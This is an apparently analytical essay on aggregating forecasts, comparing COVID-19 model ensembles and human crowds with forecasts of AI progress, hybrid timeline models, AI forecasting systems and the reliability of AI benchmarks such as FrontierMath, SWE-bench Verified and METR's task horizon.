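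Two smaller studies of Germany and Poland fit this picture. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* found that ensembles did well in autumn 2020 but did not clearly dominate the individual models. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* found that ensembles did very well relative to single models in early 2021, although the models struggled to predict the March rebound in cases caused by the Alpha variant.

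Ensembles forecast poorly when their models made the same errors. In the US, models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, and so did the ensemble. In some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, its 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. The worst week for its four-week forecasts was in early December 2020, when 15 of the 26 other models did better.

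US case forecasts had the same weakness. Lopez and colleagues found that only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline at state level, including the Hub's ensemble and another team's ensemble. But no team's 50% intervals contained the outcome more than 36% of the time, so even the ensembles' forecasts were unreliable.

A good ensemble needs few members. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance*, recombined the European models for five countries into ensembles of every size the data allowed. Ensembles of four models achieved most of the improvement, roughly as expected from the rule above, and larger ones were mainly more consistent. Becker and colleagues recommend using four to six models.

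They also compared ensembles that mixed different kinds of model with ensembles of one kind, and found no clear advantage for the mixed ones. This is consistent with the identity, because more spread reduces the crowd's error only if the individual forecasts stay equally accurate. If the truth is 100, forecasts of 90 and 110 average to 100, and so do forecasts of 60 and 140. The second pair has 16 times the spread, but its members' squared errors are also 16 times as large. Errors cancel only when they are in opposite directions, and models of different kinds can still all miss the same new variant.

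### Crowds of people in the pandemic

In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich surveyed 41 infectious-disease modellers in 13 weekly surveys, with about 19 taking part in a typical week, and averaged their probabilities with equal weights. The pooled forecast ranked in the top half of all forecasts on 36 of 44 questions, and its average rank was better than that of any modeller who answered regularly.

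The pool was useful before there was much data to model. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, it gave a 46% chance that more than 250,000 Americans would die by the end of the year. In late March, a computer model used by the federal government predicted 81,000 deaths. The actual toll was more than 330,000.

In the first four surveys, the same modellers' pooled forecast of cases at the end of the week was on average 51% too low. Recchia and colleagues describe the survey of 16 and 17 March, in which 18 modellers gave a combined 80% interval for reported US cases of 7,061 to 24,180 by 22 March and 10,500 to 81,500 by 29 March. The actual counts were 33,404 and 139,061. Averaging their forecasts could not correct this error, because nearly all of the modellers had underestimated how fast the count would rise. From the fifth survey on, the average error was only 2.5%. By then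 the modellers were getting weekly feedback on their earlier forecasts, but growth also slowed that spring, which would have made the task easier.

A larger crowd forecast the first Omicron wave in a tournament that Metaculus ran with the Virginia Department of Health from November 2021 to March 2022. In total, 129 users made 8,355 predictions on 60 questions, with about 25 to 30 people forecasting each question. Their combined case forecasts were about as accurate as the US Hub's ensemble of modelling teams' forecasts one to four weeks ahead, and slightly better at one week.

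This match is weaker evidence for human judgement than it seems, because users could read the Hub's published forecasts and the crowd may have matched the ensemble partly by copying it. The tournament's organisers hid the crowd's forecast for the first three-sevenths of each question's open period to encourage independent thinking, but they could not hide the models' forecasts. Both the crowd and the ensemble also underestimated the Omicron surge. On some questions, cases rose above the highest value users could enter, which made the crowd's underestimate worse.

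The vaccination questions are better evidence that the crowd added something. Most of its forecasts of vaccine uptake made at least three weeks ahead were within one percentage point of the outcome. At longer horizons, its forecasts were usually more accurate than a straight line through recent data. The crowd also updated quickly. Its probability that Omicron was less deadly than Delta rose from 67% to 80% over two days in December, as two studies of hospital admissions came out.

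In the last round, users all extrapolated the same decline in cases, so they expected the highest point of the next 12 weeks to come at the beginning. The BA.2 variant then caused another wave, and cases were highest on the last day, 84 days later than the crowd had predicted.

### The median forecast in the XPT

The XPT provides the best evidence so far on combining forecasts about AI, although its resolved questions also cover other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. If scores follow a bell curve, that would place the median forecast at about the 84th percentile of participants.

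The XPT's median forecast showed only weak signs of beating a rule that predicts no change, and no signs of beating one that predicts the trend will continue. The tournament's mix of questions favoured both rules, so this result doesn't show that extrapolation is the best way to forecast AI.

On the AI questions, the forecasters mostly made the same errors. Superforecasters and experts had both thought an olympiad gold by 2025 very unlikely, so any average of their probabilities would also have been very low. With so many participants, nearly all the unrelated errors would have cancelled, so recruiting another thousand similar people would have changed little. The participants had read the same published results and discussed the questions in teams. Discussion can make each person more accurate, but it also makes their mistakes more alike, so averaging removes less of the error.

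Survey organisers can introduce an error that respondents share. In its survey for 2025, AI Digest told respondents that the best score on the hacking test Cybench was 35%. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) acknowledges that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The median forecast of 62% was 20 points too low. If respondents had applied the same growth in the odds of success to the correct figure, they would have forecast about 71%, so the outdated number could explain nearly half the error. Surveying more people would not have fixed this, because anyone who relied on the form would have started from the same outdated number.

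### Mean or median

The European Hub began with the mean and switched to the median in July 2021, after a few wildly wrong forecasts had made the ensemble's ranges extremely wide. Sherratt and colleagues later compared the two methods over the whole year. The table shows each method's error relative to a baseline forecast of "no change", with all models weighted equally. A figure below 1 means the method did better than the baseline.

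| Forecast horizon | Cases, mean | Cases, median | Deaths, mean | Deaths, median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 week | 0.61 | 0.64 | 1.81 | 0.61 |
| 2 weeks | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.29 | 0.54 |
| 3 weeks | 0.82 | 0.72 | 1.17 | 0.53 |
| 4 weeks | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

One forecast that is off by a factor of a hundred can badly distort the mean of a set of forecasts but hardly moves the median. The European deaths ensemble would have done worse than the baseline at three of the four horizons if the Hub had kept using the mean.

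The case for the median is less clear for AI risk. Suppose nine people put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and a tenth puts it at 20%. The median is 0.1% and the mean is about 2.1%, roughly 20 times higher. An epidemic model that forecasts a million deaths in Finland has malfunctioned, and ignoring it is sensible. The person who says 20% may also be wrong, or she may have thought of something the others missed, but the median is 0.1% either way. When missing a real danger would do great harm, readers should see the mean as well.

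The median has a practical advantage for dates because some people answer "never", which can't be averaged with a year such as 2040. Combining people's date ranges also requires choosing whether to average the endpoints or the probabilities. The Hubs averaged range endpoints, and McAndrew and Reich averaged probabilities. Suppose one forecaster's 80% range for some AI milestone is 2028 to 2032 and another's is 2050 to 2060. Averaging the endpoints gives 2039 to 2046, years that neither forecaster considers likely. Averaging the probabilities keeps both possibilities and gives a much wider range.

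A range can also be too wide to be useful. All 13 of the modellers' pooled 90% intervals for weekly cases contained the outcome, and the researchers suspected that the intervals were too broad. But forecasters disagree so much about AI that a range too narrow to reflect their disagreement is probably a worse mistake than one that is too wide.

### Weighting by track record

Giving more weight to forecasters with better track records rarely improved combined COVID-19 forecasts. Weighting the modellers by past performance did not significantly improve their pooled forecast, because the same modeller could do well one week and badly the next. In Europe, Becker and colleagues tested ensembles of only the three, five, eight or ten best models from the previous four weeks, with and without extra weight for the best of those. These usually performed about as well as the full ensemble and sometimes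 worse, especially for deaths.

Weighting forecasts by past scores made the mean less vulnerable to bad forecasts. In the European data, it cut the error of the mean forecast of deaths one week ahead from 1.81 times the baseline's to 0.65 times. The unweighted median had an error of 0.61 times the baseline's. Becker and colleagues also cite one US study in which a more elaborate weighting scheme improved forecasts of deaths, though not of cases.

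Economists have long known that weighting forecasts equally is hard to beat, and they call this the "forecast combination puzzle". A common explanation is that unequal weights have to be estimated. Four weeks of scores are weak evidence of which model is better, so weights based on them add noise. A model's recent record may also reflect conditions that are about to change. For example, a model that extrapolates steep growth will score very well until the peak.

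Both problems are worse for AI. Few AI forecasts have resolved, and weights based on them would mainly reward people who expect fast progress, whether or not they are skilled. In the XPT, weighting forecasters by accuracy would hardly have changed the estimates of catastrophic risk, because participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk.

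Track records are more useful for deciding whom to leave out. In the XPT, the gap between the public and the other participants was far larger than any gap between experts and superforecasters. Becker and colleagues note that their data included no clearly poor models, so their results are not evidence against removing consistently bad forecasters.

### Pushing the average away from 50%

An average of probabilities can be too cautious when people know different things. Suppose an event starts at 50%, and three people each have an independent piece of evidence that raises their probability to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone with all three pieces would multiply the 7:3 odds together three times and get about 93%. Some forecasters therefore push the average away from 50%, usually by raising its odds to a power greater than 1 (the right power in this example is 3).

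If the three people had all read the same article, they would have only one piece of evidence among them, and 70% would be right. The proper adjustment depends on how much their information overlaps, which is hard to measure. The Hub evaluations don't show how large it should be, because the teams forecast ranges for counts, not probabilities of yes-or-no events.

AI forecasters probably share much of their information, and pushing their average toward 0% or 100% also magnifies any mistake they share. A simple average of the two XPT groups' probabilities of olympiad gold by 2025 is about 5.5%. The event happened, and squaring the odds would have cut its probability to about 0.3%, a sixteenth of the average. For AI, it seems safer to leave the average unadjusted, at least until more resolved questions show that crowds have been too cautious about both likely and unlikely events.

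### Who is in the crowd

Whom organisers invite affects which errors a crowd of forecasters shares. The AI Digest recruited through its channels and contacts, and half of its respondents expected human-level machines by 2030. Well-known AI researchers, including Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, shared their forecasts, and the AI Digest thinks some of their followers may have taken part.

The Forecasting Research Institute instead built its panel by seeking out accomplished people in several fields. At launch, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The median expert's date for AGI was 2050. Differences in how the surveys defined the milestone hardly account for a gap of 20 years. The panel also answered more than a year later, after rapid progress that should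 have moved its date closer. Recruitment is the more likely explanation, because people who follow a newsletter about AI trends tend to think those trends are important.

The mix of professions on the panel mattered much less. The institute compared the expert groups' early forecasts on each question and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, not many more than chance would produce. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical than computer scientists. But the public forecast less progress than the experts on 71% of the questions.

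In those first surveys, 23% of experts and 6% of the public expected AI to solve nearly all of FrontierMath by the end of 2030. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026, so most people in both groups seem to have been too cautious. Combining the two groups in any proportion would still have left a majority with the wrong answer.

The way forecasters are recruited distorts some forecasts more than others. The AI Digest's respondents predicted test scores about equally well regardless of when they expected human-level AI, so a crowd of AI enthusiasts may forecast next year's benchmark scores quite well. The crowd's date for AGI is less reliable, because it depends mostly on the beliefs that led people to join.

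Using the median does little to prevent this when opinion splits into two camps. Suppose one camp expects a milestone in 2030 and the other in 2055. If 60 of 100 respondents come from the early camp, the median is 2030 and the mean is 2040. If only 40 do, the median jumps to 2055 while the mean moves to 2045. A modest change in who receives the survey can thus shift the median by 25 years, even if nobody changes their mind. Reporting each camp's size and median date separately avoids this and lets readers decide how much weight to give each camp.

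## Human judgement, computer models and hybrids

Crowds of people and ensembles of models both smooth out individual mistakes, but they draw on different information. A computer model projects from recent counts and a few assumptions about how a disease spreads. A person who sees the same counts may also know that the government announced a lockdown yesterday. Three groups of researchers compared the two kinds of forecast during epidemics, and some then tried to combine them.

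### Cases and deaths in Germany and Poland

From 12 October 2020 to 1 March 2021, Bosse and colleagues collected weekly forecasts of reported cases and deaths in Germany and Poland, one to four weeks ahead. Most of the 32 participants came from the London research centre that ran the study. Over the 21 weeks, the combined forecasts typically included six participants and never more than ten. Most participants dropped out after their first submission, and the only two who forecast every week were study authors.

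The researchers compared the crowd's forecasts with an ensemble of about five models from other teams and with two simple models of their own. One kept the reproduction number R at its latest value, and the other calculated deaths from reported cases. The table shows each method's weighted interval score (WIS) two weeks ahead, divided by the ensemble's, so a figure below 1 means the method did better than the ensemble.

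| Forecast | Cases | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Model that keeps R fixed | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Model that calculates deaths from cases | not used | 1.22 |
| Ensemble of other teams' models | 1 | 1 |

The crowd had 11% less error than the ensemble on cases and 26% more on deaths. When German cases peaked in November 2020, every method missed the peak and forecast too many cases. The crowd adjusted fastest and the ensemble slowest. Bosse and colleagues suggest that participants may have known about the partial lockdown announced on 2 November and the stricter testing rules that followed on 11 November, neither of which was yet visible in the counts.

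Deaths suit models better because they follow cases after a delay. Suppose 2% of people with reported cases die, half of them two weeks after the report and half three weeks after, and the last three weekly case counts were 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000. A model could then forecast 300 deaths next week and 600 the week after, using only cases already reported.

| Weeks ahead | Cases that lead to these deaths | Expected deaths |
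| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,000 and 20,000, both already reported | 100 + 200 = 300 |
| 2 | 20,000 and 40,000, both already reported | 200 + 400 = 600 |
| 3 | 40,000, already reported, and next week's cases | 400 + an unknown number |
| 4 | The next two weeks' cases | unknown |

For the first two weeks, a model can calculate deaths from cases already reported, which a computer does much better than a person judging by eye. From the third week on, the model needs a forecast of cases, which is harder to make. Consistent with this, the model that calculated deaths from cases beat the crowd one and two weeks ahead but lost to it three and four weeks ahead.

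The crowd was badly overconfident about cases. Its 90% ranges contained the outcome 55% of the time two weeks ahead and only 38% four weeks ahead. Participants hardly widened their ranges at longer horizons. Their medians were still good enough to beat the models, so Bosse and colleagues suggest widening people's ranges afterwards by a standard amount.

Mixing the forecasts helped only where the crowd forecast well. Adding the crowd and the fixed-R model to the ensemble reduced its error on cases two weeks ahead by about 10%, but increased its error on deaths by 1% two weeks ahead and by 5% four weeks ahead. The model that calculated deaths from cases would have improved the ensemble's death forecasts at every horizon, even though its own forecasts were worse than the ensemble's, because a less accurate model can still pull the ensemble's median in the right direction.

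### People forecast R, a model does the rest

Bosse and colleagues had also proposed a closer combination, in which people forecast how fast the epidemic would grow and a model converted that growth into case numbers. They tried it in the UK from 24 May to 16 August 2021 (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023, *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*). Participants could forecast cases and deaths directly, or start from a model's estimate of R and adjust it for the coming weeks. A simulation then calculated cases and deaths from their R values.

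The researchers offered small prizes, ran a public leaderboard and sent weekly reminders. Forecasts came from 90 accounts, but a typical week had 17 participants and only six forecasts of R. The researchers made 22% of the forecasts. The next table shows the error two weeks ahead relative to the European Forecast Hub's ensemble, on both the plain and the logarithmic score.

| Forecast | Cases, plain | Cases, logarithmic | Deaths, plain | Deaths, logarithmic |
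| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| R, then simulation | 1.20 | 0.93 | 2.10 | 1.98 |
| Both combined | 1.05 | 0.91 | 1.06 | 0.97 |

For cases, the hybrid did worse than the ensemble on the plain score but better on the logarithmic one. Its forecasts were higher than the others around the peak of 17 July, when the plain score penalizes misses most. Asking people for a growth rate spares them the compounding they tend to get wrong, but they can still keep the rate high for too long.

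For deaths, the hybrid's error was about twice the ensemble's, and its 90% ranges contained the outcome only 46% of the time. The simulation used the previous four weeks to estimate the share of reported cases that would die, then held that share constant. But the share was changing quickly in the summer of 2021. Vaccination and growing immunity lowered it, the Delta variant may have raised it, and the European football championship probably shifted infections towards younger people. Participants could not change the share or see how many deaths their R values implied.

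The design therefore failed at a step that participants did not control, so the result is weak evidence about whether people can forecast R usefully. The case results are also hard to interpret, because participants could preview the cases that their R values implied, and some may have adjusted R until the cases looked right. Better forecasters tended to improve when they used R and weaker ones tended to get worse, but that comparison is based on very few people.

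This time the people who forecast deaths directly had 11% less error than the ensemble on the plain score, the reverse of the German and Polish result. Bosse and colleagues think some models may have been slower than people to adjust to a change in the share of cases that ended in death. UK deaths also rose steadily throughout, which made them fairly easy to extrapolate. The ensemble included the combined crowd forecast, so the measured gaps are probably smaller than the true ones.

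Other researchers had mixed results too. Farrow and colleagues, cited in both Bosse studies, found that a combined human forecast beat computer models for two US influenza seasons but did slightly worse for the 2014–15 outbreak of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, in the Americas. McAndrew and colleagues found that people forecast COVID-19 cases as well as an ensemble of models did, but forecast deaths less well. They also found that ensembles combining human and model forecasts did better than ensembles of either alone.

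### A hypothesis about where each helps

These studies suggest that judgement adds most when no model includes the cause of a change, such as a lockdown or a new testing rule. Models add most when the outcome follows, after a known delay, from something already counted. The UK deaths results suggest that the link between that count and the outcome must also stay stable.

This is a hypothesis, and chikungunya counts against a simple version of it. Modellers had little experience of that disease in the Americas, which should have favoured human judgement, but the forecasters had no experience of it either. People may need to have seen something similar before to forecast well. That would make judgement less useful for forecasting AI, where the most important questions concern systems that nobody has seen.

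### Leading indicators for AI

To apply the hypothesis to AI, a forecaster needs an equivalent of reported cases, something measurable now that determines a later outcome. Candidates are the chips and data centres companies have announced, the computing power they have already bought, and the number of people using their products.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, offers a partial test. It tells a detailed story in which AI systems take over coding and then become far more capable than people during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checked the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that, by its main measure, progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, though the figure varied a lot between the quantities measured.

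| Quantity | Prediction | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Speed-up of AI research from using AI | Noticeable by the end of 2025 | Behind pace |

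Announced chips and data centres are the closest equivalent in AI to reported cases. Companies order them long before they can use them, so forecasters can use the orders to estimate next year's computing power, much as the model estimated deaths from cases. The scenario's prediction of computing power was also among its better ones. The link is looser than the one between cases and deaths, because a company can delay or cancel a data centre after announcing it. Outsiders also can't see how companies use the chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that no company trained a model in 2025 with much more computing power than OpenAI had used for GPT-4.5, but it calls its uncertainty about this extremely wide.

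Computing power that companies have already bought is a much poorer guide to what AI systems will be able to do. The AI Futures Project says that most of its uncertainty about dates comes from predicting ability from computing power. In 2025 computing power stayed mostly on pace, but the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 72% to 74.5% by the middle of the year, when the scenario had expected 85%. METR's task horizon, measured at 80% success, grew at 1.04 times the pace of the project's central forecast. The ratio between computing power and ability therefore varies with the test and can change when someone invents a new training method. It resembles the share of UK COVID-19 cases that ended in death in 2021, which the simulation wrongly held constant.

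Figures for the use of AI products usually give little advance warning of revenue, because companies don't tend to publish them first and the money comes in soon after use. In September 2025, a single announcement gave both the growth in use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (more than tenfold in three months), and its annualised revenue (more than $500 million). Even if a company published its usage figures first, they would give only a few weeks' warning, since customers pay by the month or by the amount they use. The scenario's revenue forecast was close, but one close forecast doesn't show that the method behind it was reliable. Respondents to the AI Digest's survey guessed about half the true total for three companies.

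Of the three candidates, only computing power has both a long delay and publicly available data to count, and its most reliable predictions are of further growth in computing power. Forecasts of AI capabilities still depend heavily on judgement.

### Why simple rules beat the XPT's participants

In the XPT, individual experts and superforecasters did not beat either of two simple forecasts, "no change" and "the trend continues", over the 38 resolved questions. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or slowly changing quantities whose trends continued.

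Suppose a tournament asks about ten unrelated events, each with a true probability of 5%. One forecaster correctly gives each event 5%, while a cruder rule always gives 0%. The chance that none of the events happens is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and in that case the rule gets a perfect Brier score of 0 while the forecaster gets 0.0025. If one event happens, the forecaster does better, with an average score of 0.0925 against the rule's 0.1. The forecaster would win over hundreds of questions, but the rule wins a tournament this small more often than not.

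When a slow-moving quantity keeps following its trend, every departure from that trend adds error to a forecast, even if the forecaster had a sensible reason for it. People depart from the trend in different directions, which may be why the median of all participants did slightly better than "no change" although individual participants didn't.

The rules' success therefore doesn't carry over to AI. On the mathematics test, scores rose well beyond what most participants expected, so a forecast of "no change" would have been even less accurate than theirs. For carbon capture, where participants expected a boom that never came, "no change" would have been much closer. Pooling both kinds of question into one score hides this difference. Forecasts of AI benchmarks should be compared with the recent trend, and forecasters should have to give a specific reason for departing from it.

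### A hybrid for AI timelines

The best-known hybrid forecast in AI comes from the AI Futures Project, whose *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates when AI will fully automate coding and when it will become much better than the best people at nearly all mental work. The model combines growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers with the speed-up that AI gives to research. Data on task horizons strongly influence its results.

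The model depends on its authors' judgement in at least three places, including the choice of values that no data settle. The most important of these is how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The December 2025 version put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because the group had become less optimistic about that early speed-up. So a single change of opinion can move the date by more than most new benchmark results would.

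The authors also ran their own scenario, *AI 2027*, through the model. They had earlier found progress at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. The scenario put the rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence between January and December 2027, 21 to 32 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives about 32 to 49 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. But the authors also expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they first set the model to reproduce the stretched dates without a slowdown, then added the slowdown. This moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

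Finally, each author gives a personal forecast that can differ from the model's. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was 2029, while Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In April 2025, two versions of the earlier model gave 2027 and 2028 for a similar milestone, but one of the forecasters behind it gave a median of 2030, partly because the model might be missing something.

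That last adjustment resembles what gave the crowd its advantage in Germany, where people allowed for causes that no model contained. It's sensible, but it makes the hybrid hard to check, because if the forecast is wrong, a critic can't easily tell whether the equations, the chosen values or the final adjustment caused the error. Publishing the model's own date next to each author's date helps, and the group does publish personal forecasts separately.

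A mistake also affected the comparison with real progress. The group's original chart showed the task horizon growing faster than its model implied. The task horizon had grown at 0.66 times the pace in that chart, but at 1.04 times the pace of the model's central path, so the scenario looks too fast by the first measure and about right by the second.

### AI systems as forecasters

In 2026, AI systems became good enough at forecasting that the distinction between human and computer forecasts became less clear. Unlike epidemic models, these systems mostly use large language models to search the news, look up how often similar events have happened, produce several forecasts and combine them.

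The main evidence is the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026. ForecastBench continuously tests AI forecasters on questions the institute generates automatically from data series, such as share prices, and on questions it takes from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

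"Indistinguishable" is a weak finding by itself, because the two sides may be equally accurate or there may be too few questions to detect a difference. The institute's test gave Cassi's system a p-value of 0.41, which is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if both sides were equally accurate. The other systems had p-values of 0.14 to 0.16. None of these values is low enough to separate the two sides.

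Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* sets out the strongest objections, though the company has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' forecasts. The superforecasters forecast once, in July 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update. AI systems keep improving and answer new questions, so the institute has to adjust statistically for the difficulty of each set of questions. The institute accepts that this comparison gets less reliable over time and plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. Good Judgment adds that superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts, and that earlier research found teams more accurate than individuals.

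It also suggests that the AI systems may copy the market. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) tested this for all 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of 11 August. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the market price they had received, and none did reliably better after correcting for the number of forecasters tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to doing so. This weakens the claim for the AI systems, but the superforecasters hadn't shown they could beat the price either.

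On 5 September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition with live questions, for the first time, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, the Hindustan Times reported. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and all the questions resolved within about four months. The scoring also rewards entrants for staying close to the right answer for longer, which probably favours software that can update every day.

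Metaculus has also compared a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems. The professionals won all four quarterly comparisons published by May 2026, but those covered mid-2024 to mid-2025, before the newest systems existed. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but he changed his mind within a year. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says the systems are now close to the best people, partly because they can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. He works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, but he still compares the recent results to exhibition matches.

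There is much less evidence that these systems forecast well on the questions that matter most for AI policy. Scott Alexander, who spoke to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports on Astral Codex Ten that a test about a year earlier found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. The researchers thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions. Nobody has tested AI systems on forecasts over decades, but at least one such record exists for people. *Long range subjective probability* scores forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about borders and nuclear weapons, for which the answers were complete only in 2022.

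### Whether AI forecasters share human errors about AI

If AI systems and people misjudged AI progress in different directions, averaging their forecasts would cancel some of the error. The little evidence available suggests that they err in the same direction. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters both gave only about a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. If OpenAI's September proof holds, AI has now solved one. Events that a good forecaster gives a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, so a single miss proves little. Alexander's stronger point is that both kinds of forecaster have underestimated AI progress every year.

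The errors are likely to match, because AI forecasters learn from text that people wrote, including years of cautious predictions about AI. They also read the same news, and many start from the same market prices. De Neufville says their main strength is that they can ground almost every part of a forecast in base rates and detailed analysis. That is a thorough version of the method that seems to have made superforecasters too cautious about benchmark scores.

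Instructing a system to adopt the views of people who expect very fast progress doesn't fix the problem. Researchers at the institute told Alexander that the system then just raises every AI-related estimate, without working out what those views would imply for each question. Like doubling every forecast, that would improve some estimates and worsen others.

The researchers disagree about whether a persistent bias exists. Some regard the misses of 2022 to 2026 as one large, correlated mistake, since progress on one AI test tends to go with progress on the others. They expect future forecasts to be no more likely to be too low than too high. Others think AI is an unusual field, in which base rates predict less accurately than a general theory about what more computing power will achieve. A few years of resolved questions from a period of fast progress aren't enough to show which view is right.

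Developers can give an AI system only the information available on a past date, score its forecasts, change its instructions and run it again, an experiment they can't run on people. Someone could do this for AI benchmarks in 2023 and 2024 and measure how closely the system's errors resemble those of the experts and superforecasters. The system would have to use a language model trained before the outcomes were known, because a later model's training data may include them, but those older models are weaker forecasters.

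Many respondents to the AI Digest survey probably started from outdated figures, an error that AI forecasters could already reduce. A system that checks the latest published numbers every day would catch these errors, even if it is no better than people at predicting what comes next.

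## How well the outcomes can be measured

Checking the latest published figure helps a forecaster only if it measures what she is forecasting. Statisticians score a forecast against a recorded outcome, which they call the ground truth. For COVID-19, it was usually a count that an official agency or university published every week. For AI, it may be a test score, a company's rating of its own product or a panel's opinion, and any of these can change or disappear before the forecast comes due.

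### What a COVID-19 count measured

COVID-19 counts had many faults. Reported cases left out everyone who never took a test, and governments kept changing the rules about who could get one. Hospitals reported late, especially around weekends and holidays, and health departments later added old deaths in batches or removed duplicates. Countries also counted deaths differently. Some counted people who died after a positive test, and others counted people whose death certificate mentioned the disease, whether or not they had taken a test.

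The definition of a COVID-19 death greatly affected the count in England. Until the summer of 2020, the English count included anyone who had tested positive and later died, even if they died months later of something else. On 12 August the government began counting only deaths within 28 days of a positive test, and the UK total fell from 46,706 to 41,329. That change would have turned a correct forecast of more than 45,000 UK deaths by mid-August into an incorrect one.

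Forecasters could work with these faults because each question named one data series in advance. A steady error also has little effect on a forecast of growth. If tests find one in five infections every week, reported cases double whenever infections double. But if infections double while the share that tests find drops from one in five to one in ten, reported cases stay flat, and a forecaster who correctly predicted the doubling gets a bad score.

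A death count also has no maximum, and 200 deaths are twice as many as 100. Most AI benchmarks have a maximum score, and a score of 40% doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 20%.

### Tests that run out

Tier 4, the hardest section of FrontierMath, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best AI system solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last problem that no system had solved. Fourteen months after the launch, Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores could no longer distinguish strong systems. This was quick but not exceptional, since Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

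If a benchmark saturates before the date a question asks about, scoring the forecasts penalises people who expected too little progress but not those who expected too much. Suppose that in July 2025 one person expected Tier 4 to saturate by the end of 2025, another expected it to saturate in September 2026, and the second was right. If the question asks for the best score at the end of 2026, both forecast about 100% and are rated as accurate, although the first expected progress more than twice as fast as it was. Someone who forecast 50% is rated as inaccurate.

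Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that, even below its ceiling, a benchmark can usually show that one AI system is better than another but not how much better. A rise from 40% to 50% may reflect a small improvement or a huge one, depending on which problems were still unsolved. Forecasters can still predict the score, but judging whether progress is speeding up requires a scale on which equal distances mean equal gains.

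### Tests with errors

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems that people had checked for mistakes. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that its models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of the audited problems (about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

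The errors found in the audit probably explain why the best score at the end of 2025 fell about seven points short of the AI Digest survey's median forecast. Epoch AI doubted that errors in the benchmark had held scores down, because other analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10%. With errors in at least 16% of the problems, a model that solved every problem correctly but failed every faulty test would score about 84%. Models had collectively solved slightly more than that, so some of them must have passed faulty tests, perhaps because they remembered the expected answer. The survey's respondents may have forecast too high a score without overestimating what the models could do.

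FrontierMath had errors too. Epoch AI found them in 42% of the problems and released a corrected version in June 2026. The survey's almost exact forecast of the 2025 score was therefore for the version with errors. On the corrected problems, the score might have been several points higher or lower, and the forecast would then look good but not almost exact.

Health departments also revised their counts, and England's revision removed more than a tenth of the UK's recorded deaths. But anyone could see the size of the change and rescore old forecasts against the new series. When a benchmark is corrected, someone has to run the old models again on the corrected problems, which can be impossible if companies have withdrawn them.

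### How METR calculates the task horizon

METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the task horizon as a measure that has no ceiling and uses a meaningful unit, human working time. The version METR introduced in January 2026 uses 228 software tasks, each with an automatic check of the result.

METR first estimates how long each task takes a human. It recruits software engineers, typically for about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable times, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead. METR then runs each AI system on the tasks several times and records successes and failures, ignoring how long the AI takes.

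The last step fits a curve to the results:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time in minutes)

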